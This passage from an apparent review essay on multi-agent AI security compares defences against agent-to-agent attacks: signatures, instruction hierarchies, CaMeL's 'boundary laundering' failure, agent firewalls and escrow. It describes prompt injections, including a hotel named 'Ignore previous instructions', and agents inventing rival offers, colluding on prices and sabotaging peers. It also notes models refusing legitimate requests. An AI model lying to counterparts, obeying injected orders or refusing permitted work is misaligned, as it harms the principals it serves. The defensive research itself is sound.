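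*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a third review, suggests that better lists of threats alone wouldn't produce better evidence. It covers 22 studies in which researchers attacked real agents and released code, prompts or data. Most of the evidence came from single agents. Baek and colleagues warn that this describes their selection and not the whole field, but they usefully distinguish threats that someone has named from threats that someone has tested.

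### What older fields supply

Security researchers use the term social engineering for tricking people into breaking security, for example with a false pretext, invented authority or a fake deadline. The cases of the courier's insurance question and the three auditors both involve these methods, so the field already has terms for much of what security lists leave out. But those terms came from observing human victims. Huang and colleagues generated bizarre bargaining strategies from Wikipedia articles that sometimes worked on agents, and a catalogue of tricks that fool people would probably not include them.

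Fraud law has a standard for when persuasion becomes wrongful, which the security definitions lack. The details vary, but fraud generally requires a false statement of fact, made knowingly or recklessly to get someone to rely on it, and a loss because they did. The claim of a rival offer was false, the buyer's agent relied on it, and the buyer lost $140 compared with an even split. A high opening price isn't fraud, so this standard is close to what the formal definition of a cross-principal attack needed to define an honest counterpart.

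The requirement of knowledge is harder to apply. If the seller only told its agent to get a good price and the agent invented the other customer itself, the seller may not have known about the lie, and it is unclear what it would mean for the agent to know. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this general problem the specification-execution gap, the difference between what a principal intended and how the agent interpreted it. Fraud law also gives a buyer little protection when its agent volunteers its limit, since nobody has deceived the agent.

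Collusion between agents is the case that fits security lists worst. Competition law covers it, but also has difficulty with silent price matching. Evidence from real markets suggests that pricing software can raise prices without open communication. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. In areas with two or three competitors, margins rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms that had no explicit way to communicate. These algorithms weren't language models, so the figure isn't a forecast for agents.

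A marketplace can go further than the law by banning coordinated pricing in its terms, even when the agents never exchanged a message, and suspending sellers whose prices rise together. This avoids having to prove an agreement in court, but innocent sellers' prices could also rise together when their costs go up. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may also have little incentive to bring prices down.

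All of these fields rely on holding someone responsible. An employee who lies to customers may lose their job, but dismissal is not an effective penalty for an agent that its operator can delete and restart under a new name. The principal has to bear the penalty, which requires a reliable record of whose agent said what.

### Whether a new category would add clutter

Security teams already have too many lists. An OWASP crosswalk, described in OWASP's *Resources Library*, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to the controls in other frameworks. Someone who has to work through all of that could reasonably ask for better definitions instead of a 52nd entry. Adding an entry to a top-ten list would also displace an existing one.

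*The Agent Incident Registry* assigned at least one of OWASP's ten codes to all 451 of its records within the list's scope. This shows that the list can classify these incidents, but not that each code helps identify a useful defence. An incident can have several codes, and ASI01 is broad enough to fit almost any case in which an attacker's content affected an agent.

Incident records also contain only harm that somebody noticed. This matters more now that OWASP has used thousands of real incidents to help rank its 2026 list for LLM applications. A buyer who never discovers the lie about the rival customer won't report it, so overpayments of this kind will rank low even if they are common.

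Attacks between agents may also be rare so far. The Gradient Institute consulted marketplaces, insurers, banks and startups in mid-2026 and found that companies seldom connect agents to each other by design. Agents from the company Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. This makes the omissions in today's lists understandable and is a fair reason to wait before adding these attacks to a top ten.

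Widening existing entries would probably be enough to cover relays and false witnesses. The entry on identity could include an agent that asks a question on someone else's behalf, and several accounts that secretly have one owner. A team that already tracks who may use which credential would be well placed to investigate both.

Widening ASI07 to include lies is riskier. Authentication and encryption address forged and intercepted messages, but a company could easily assume that they cover the whole entry. A broader ASI07 would need separate tests for whether the agent can detect a forged message and how much its principal loses when an authentic message is false.

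## Defences and the attacks each one stops

Security engineers can already verify who sent a message, stop outsiders' instructions from taking over an agent, and restrict what the agent passes on. These defences stop many of the attacks described so far. They are less effective against the seller who invents a rival customer, because that seller is who it claims to be and gives the buyer's agent no orders.

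### Who sent this?

*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) compares three protocols that let agents prove their identity. In A2A, each agent publishes a machine-readable card stating who it is and what it can do, and identifies itself to other agents with a short-lived digital token. The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) also uses tokens, and agents can choose to sign their messages. CORAL gives each agent a blockchain wallet whose private key signs its messages.

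A bearer token works for anyone who holds it, including a thief. A signature also covers the message text, so an attacker who changes a price in transit invalidates the signature. Louck and colleagues tested ACP and CORAL, and assessed A2A from published literature. They found that ACP's optional signatures left serious gaps, and that CORAL's public software had authentication failures despite a sound design.

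Authenticated identity stops impostors, such as the researcher in *Agents of Chaos* who copied an owner's display name. It would not have stopped the three false auditors on Microsoft's platform, who wrote from their own accounts, and it doesn't stop a seller from lying. Louck and colleagues' threat model covers attackers who want to steal data, tamper with messages or shut a service down, so it doesn't cover a seller who only overcharges for a laptop.

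Identity can still make lies less common. A garage with a verified name can build a reputation, and customers can hold it responsible for a false report.

### Whose instructions count?

Developers train models to follow the more trusted source when instructions conflict. The ranking of sources, known as the instruction hierarchy, usually places the developer's system prompt above the user and the user above tool outputs. A model that follows this hierarchy should ignore an instruction in a product description to pay $1,000, because the description is a tool output and the user never asked for that payment.

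The instruction hierarchy has no natural place for a counterpart agent, such as a seller's agent dealing with a buyer's model. If a developer puts the seller's messages in the user's slot, the model may obey the seller as if it were the buyer. If the developer treats them as tool outputs, the seller rightly gets no authority, but the model receives the messages in the same form as any other tool output, such as a weather forecast, and nothing indicates that the sender benefits from misleading it.

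In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that agents need more than a few fixed levels of instruction priority, and propose attaching a numerical rank to each instruction. Their benchmark, released in April 2026, has 853 tasks with up to 12 ranks. In the coding tasks, the model receives 12 style instructions, some of which conflict, for example by requiring indentation with two spaces, four spaces or tabs. It must write working code that follows the highest-ranked instruction in each conflict. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed only 42.7% of all tasks.

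This score partly reflects strict marking, because one mistake fails the whole task. In the half of the benchmark that doesn't involve coding, tasks average about 13 instructions to satisfy, so a model that satisfied each one 94% of the time would pass only about 45% of tasks. But models also had trouble with the ranks themselves. When Zhang and colleagues added ranks without adding instructions to satisfy, accuracy fell by 7 to 24 percentage points. When they changed the rank numbers slightly without changing their order, five of six models switched between passing and failing on at least 8% of the coding tasks.

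The benchmark assumes that a trusted party assigns the ranks. No such party exists between a buyer and a seller, and a seller would give its own messages the top rank. The buyer's software can ignore the seller's label and put all of the seller's messages at the bottom. This needs only two levels, which models handle much better. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored over 99% on some two-level tests. But ranks only settle conflicts between instructions, so they don't help the buyer's agent judge a claim such as "another customer has offered $880".

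Ranks are more useful when one agent serves several people. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) studies this, and a revised version covers 26 models. In one test, the agent guards confidential records, such as a salary database. It should answer authorised users and refuse others, some of whom falsely claim to have permission.

Many models were good at either protecting private information or helping authorised users, but not both. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for privacy but only 60.4 for helpfulness, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.3 and 97.5. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 and 92.9, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Protection also tended to weaken over a conversation. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, which is a bad sign for long negotiations.

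*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) takes these decisions away from the model. Ordinary software looks up what each user may see, and a separate copy of the model answers each user without access to the others' conversations. A final check substitutes a refusal for any reply that contains a restricted item. Fan and colleagues report that these measures protected private information in every access-control attack in the same benchmark, and that the four models they tested also became more helpful to authorised users.

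This works because an agent can't leak what it has never read, and most users' questions don't require other users' secrets. But a buyer's agent usually needs to know the buyer's limit to bargain. The final check also looks for particular strings of text, so it wouldn't detect a series of offers that could reveal the limit to the seller.

### What may flow where?

CaMeL protects an agent by dividing its work between two models. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program, such as one that fetches the meeting notes, summarises them and sends the summary to Julie. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary, but can't use any tools. An instruction hidden in the notes could distort the summary but couldn't add another recipient. The software that runs the program also records where each piece of data came from, and can block a tool call that would send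 private data to the wrong person.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, published in October 2026, explains why this protection failed in the job-applicant experiment, in which three agents each used CaMeL. The orchestrator's program correctly treated the applicant data as untrusted, but then put a summary of it into a sentence asking the notification agent to send the summary to Julie. The notification agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so its planning model read the attacker's instruction and added an email to the attacker. The paper calls this boundary laundering, because data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction when it reaches the next.

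The researchers had turned off CaMeL's rules about where data may go. A rule against sending applicants' details outside the company might have stopped the email, but the paper proves that in any system with at least two agents and one untrusted source of data, some user request will let that data reach a planning model. The proof assumes only that agents can pass tool results to one another in the ordinary way.

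Multi-CaMeL, the proposed solution, splits each message between agents into instructions and data. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instructions, and the software rejects the message if any instruction depends on tool output. In tests with five models and 949 attacked tasks per model, injections succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with multi-CaMeL. Boundary laundering was therefore rare in this benchmark, but it accounted for every attack that got past the agents' separate CaMeLs.

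CaMeL lowered the share of industrial maintenance tasks the agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. The main reason is that the agent has to plan before it reads any data, so it can't add a step if the data later shows that one is needed.

This is a serious handicap in a negotiation. The laptop buyer's agent could plan to start at $700, add $25 whenever the seller refuses, and stop at $900. An injected order to pay $1,000 would have no effect. But if the plan included a bigger increase when another customer appears, the seller could trigger it by making up a customer. The paper calls this branch steering and doesn't count it as a security failure. Leaving that step out of the plan would make the lie useless, but the agent would also be unable to respond to an honest warning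 about another customer.

CaMeL's record of where data came from also has limited value for the buyer. As with noninterference, a rule strict enough to keep the $900 limit from influencing what the seller receives would block every sensible offer. Multi-CaMeL is so far designed only for hierarchies in which each agent takes orders from one other agent, and the paper leaves agents that deal as equals to future work.

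### Firewalls between agents

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, designed two filters to protect a user's assistant when it deals with a stranger's agent, one for the stranger's messages and one for the user's data.

Suppose a travel company's agent writes that a five-star hotel costs €145 a night, that prices will double tomorrow, and that it needs the guest's medical history immediately. The incoming filter handles this message in three steps:

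1. A language model converts the message into a form with fixed fields, such as star rating and price per night.
2. An ordinary program deletes any field or value that the form doesn't allow. The form has no field for a medical history or a dire warning, so these disappear even if the message has manipulated the language model.
3. The program replaces names with labels such as "hotel_1". A hotel called "Ignore previous instructions" therefore can't give the assistant an order.

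The outgoing filter uses a language model to rewrite the user's records before the assistant reads them, keeping only the detail the task requires. A home address becomes "the Paris area", for example, and an exact age becomes "adult". This model never receives the travel company's messages, so the company can't use them to make it reveal more.

Abdelnabi and colleagues had a language model write the rules for both filters from sample conversations. They then tested the filters on the 864 attacks in ConVerse. GPT-5's results on the travel tasks show what each filter contributed:

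| Protection | Successful privacy attacks | Successful security attacks | Required parts of the plan completed (privacy runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Outgoing filter only | 29.3% | 30.8% | 98.8% |
| Incoming filter only | 20.7% | 1.1% | 95.6% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% | 95.6% |

The incoming filter provided most of the protection against security attacks. It also prevented many leaks by keeping intrusive questions from reaching the assistant. Usefulness barely changed for GPT-5 and improved for some other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 96% of the plan, up from 83%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 90.5% to 86.7%.

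These are the best results so far for a defence against a counterpart agent, but the test favoured the defence. Abdelnabi and Gomaa also helped create ConVerse, and the rules came partly from a sample of its attacks. The filters did almost as well for invented users whose conversations had not contributed to the rules. With GPT-5, 9.1% of privacy attacks on these users succeeded, compared with 6.4% for the others.

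About three quarters of the remaining security failures were upselling or similar manipulation, mostly in insurance. An unnecessary add-on has a valid name and a valid price, so it passes the filter. False data can also pass. For example, a seller could describe a worn laptop as "excellent" if the form allows that grade. Abdelnabi and colleagues admit that their filter might make such lies more convincing, because it removes pushy language that the assistant could have treated as a warning sign.

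Removing the form's field for other customers' offers would block the lie about a rival customer, but it would also keep the buyer's agent from learning about real offers. The outgoing filter is less suited to haggling than to planning a trip. Its rules let the assistant share a budget as a range, which helps a travel agent choose hotels but also lets a seller estimate how much to ask for.

Fixed forms work for hotels and insurance because people can list most of what needs saying. They would be much harder to write for two companies negotiating a contract, because the companies often disagree about the exact wording.

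### Layers of protection in one company

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* combines four controls in a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. Agents sign their messages and record what contributed to each one. A filter checks everything that enters or leaves an agent, each agent can use only the tools its role requires, and a monitor looks for unusual patterns of communication. With all four in place, 4.2% of injections succeeded, compared with 31.2% when the agents had only warnings in their system prompts.

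Signing cut the success rate of injections through messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%, but did nothing about injections through tool outputs. The filters cut those from 43% to 9.5%. The combined figure of 4.2% warrants some caution because the paper's own results for the four kinds of attack average about 3.2%. The models also date from 2024, and the attackers used a fixed set of 50 messages for each attack rather than adapting to the new controls.

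All six agents belonged to one organisation, which limits what the results imply about negotiations. A company can treat an unsigned message between its own agents as an attack, but checking signatures doesn't stop a seller's agent from lying in messages it has signed. A company also knows which of its agents should be talking to each other, whereas a buyer can't monitor whom the seller's agent talks to. Restricting tools transfers best to negotiations, because a $900 cap on a payment tool works the same way whoever tries to misuse it. Tool restrictions would also have prevented much of the sabotage among Anthropic's agents, which had administrative control of the machine they shared.

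### Is it true, and is it in the principal's interest?

Most of these defences enforce permissions by checking whether a sender is genuine, whether an instruction has authority, or whether data may go somewhere. Paying $890 for a laptop passes all of these checks, so the buyer also needs a way to tell whether the seller's claims are true and the deal is good.

The simplest defence is independent verification. In the earlier example, if garages lie about half of all safe brake pads, a garage's report that the pads are unsafe has a 33% chance of being true. An owner who approves the $300 replacement without checking has a 67% chance of wasting the money, an expected loss of $200. A reliable inspection is worth paying for if it costs less than $200.

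A second opinion has to come from a source the other agent didn't choose, or the agent asking for it could be fooled in the same way as the false auditors' victims. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest comparing prices with a trusted database and flagging implausible ones, such as a five-star hotel in central Paris for €30 a night, but they didn't test this. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's experiment with the lying scout, in which the best model made good use of conflicting reports. But the model received those reports automatically, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would seek out and pay for a second opinion.

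Some claims are hard to verify even with a signature. A seller could produce a signed offer from the rival customer, but the seller might have created the rival's account. A marketplace could deal with this by making offers binding. If the laptop buyer didn't buy, the rival would have to pay the promised $880. A seller who had invented the rival would then end up buying its own laptop and paying the marketplace's commission.

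The marketplace could also require sellers to leave a deposit, which they lose if it catches them lying. Suppose a successful lie earns the seller $G$, and the marketplace catches it with probability c before the seller benefits. Lying doesn't pay if the deposit D satisfies

cD ≥ (1 − c)G.

The lie about the rival customer earned $140. If the marketplace catches half of such lies, a deposit of $140 is enough. If it catches one in ten, the deposit has to be $1,260, which is more than the laptop is worth. Penalties therefore work much better when someone also checks claims.

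Escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer receives the goods, protects against a seller who takes the money and disappears. It can also help when the laptop arrives in worse condition than promised, if someone can judge the dispute. It does not protect against the rival customer, because the buyer receives the laptop they agreed to buy. CORAL includes automatic escrow for payments between agents, but Louck and colleagues assessed the protocol's security, not whether escrow makes agents more honest.

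Human approval is useful if the human knows something the agent doesn't. A car owner might remember that the brake pads are new. But the laptop buyer would see a price under their limit and probably approve it. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose making approval points part of an application's specification, so that software pauses the agent even if the agent doesn't decide to ask. This seems wise, since attacks in WeClawArena often got agents to act without valid approval. That experiment didn't test whether people made good decisions when asked.

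A principal can also protect itself by getting several quotes, which doesn't require detecting any lies. If an unrelated shop sells the same laptop for $760, it hardly matters whether the first seller has another customer. This protection fails if the shops have colluded, or if the agent takes the first proposal, as models often did in Microsoft's simulated market. Software could block payment until the agent has collected three quotes.

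### How far can it spread?

Some agents will be fooled, and limits on spread are meant to reduce the damage. A hop limit caps how many times agents can forward a message. With a limit of two forwards, the message that stole wallet data on Microsoft's platform would have reached three agents instead of all six in the test group.

To enforce a hop limit, the platform would have to count the hops itself, because an infected agent could reset a counter carried in the message. The platform would also have to recognise requests that agents had reworded before passing them on. Even then, a hop limit wouldn't stop short relays. For example, the courier's agent asks the buyer about their budget after a single suggestion from the seller, and a limit strict enough to prevent that would also prevent most useful delegation.

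Rate limits cap how much an agent can do in a given period. They eventually ended the wallet attack, but they would have done little against the three auditors, who needed only one message each. A limit on how many messages an agent accepts from new accounts might have worked better.

Charging for accounts makes false identities more expensive. A seller might need 25 negotiations, each under a different account, to average out the noise in a buyer's randomised offers. At $6 per account, this would cost $150, which is more than the $145 the seller gained by learning the laptop buyer's limit. But the seller could reuse the same accounts against many buyers, and posing as three auditors would cost only $18. A fee high enough to deter every such attack would also keep out honest newcomers.

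Microsoft's researchers didn't compare different limits, so it isn't clear how much any of these would have helped. Agents may also slow an attack by warning each other, as some did on that platform, though false warnings can spread the same way.

### The cost of too much suspicion

Several of the defences measurably make agents less useful. In the extreme case, an agent that refused every deal couldn't be cheated but would be useless. CaMeL left more tasks unfinished, and GPT-5.6 Sol protected private data partly by turning away people who were entitled to it. The three worst models in Li and Shi's benchmark failed their principals mainly by refusing legitimate requests.

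The laptop negotiation shows that an agent can distrust a claim without abandoning the deal. The laptop is worth $900 to the buyer, so if their agent believes there is a rival customer and pays $890, the buyer gains $10. If the agent walks away, the buyer gains nothing. The agent could instead ignore the claim and keep offering $750. The buyer then gains $150 if the rival is invented and the seller gives in, but loses the laptop and gains nothing if the rival is real.

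The agent therefore does best on average by ignoring the claim unless it is at least 93% sure that the rival exists. Even if a lying seller gave in only half the time, the agent would need to be 87% sure before paying $890. These thresholds are high because the laptop is barely a bargain at $890, so the buyer loses almost nothing by missing it.

Wrongly disbelieving the garage would cost the owner much more with the brakes. They are only 33% likely to be unsafe, but if the owner can't get a second opinion before driving, the $300 replacement is worthwhile as long as a brake failure would cost more than $900. The owner's agent should pay for the new pads even though the garage is probably lying.
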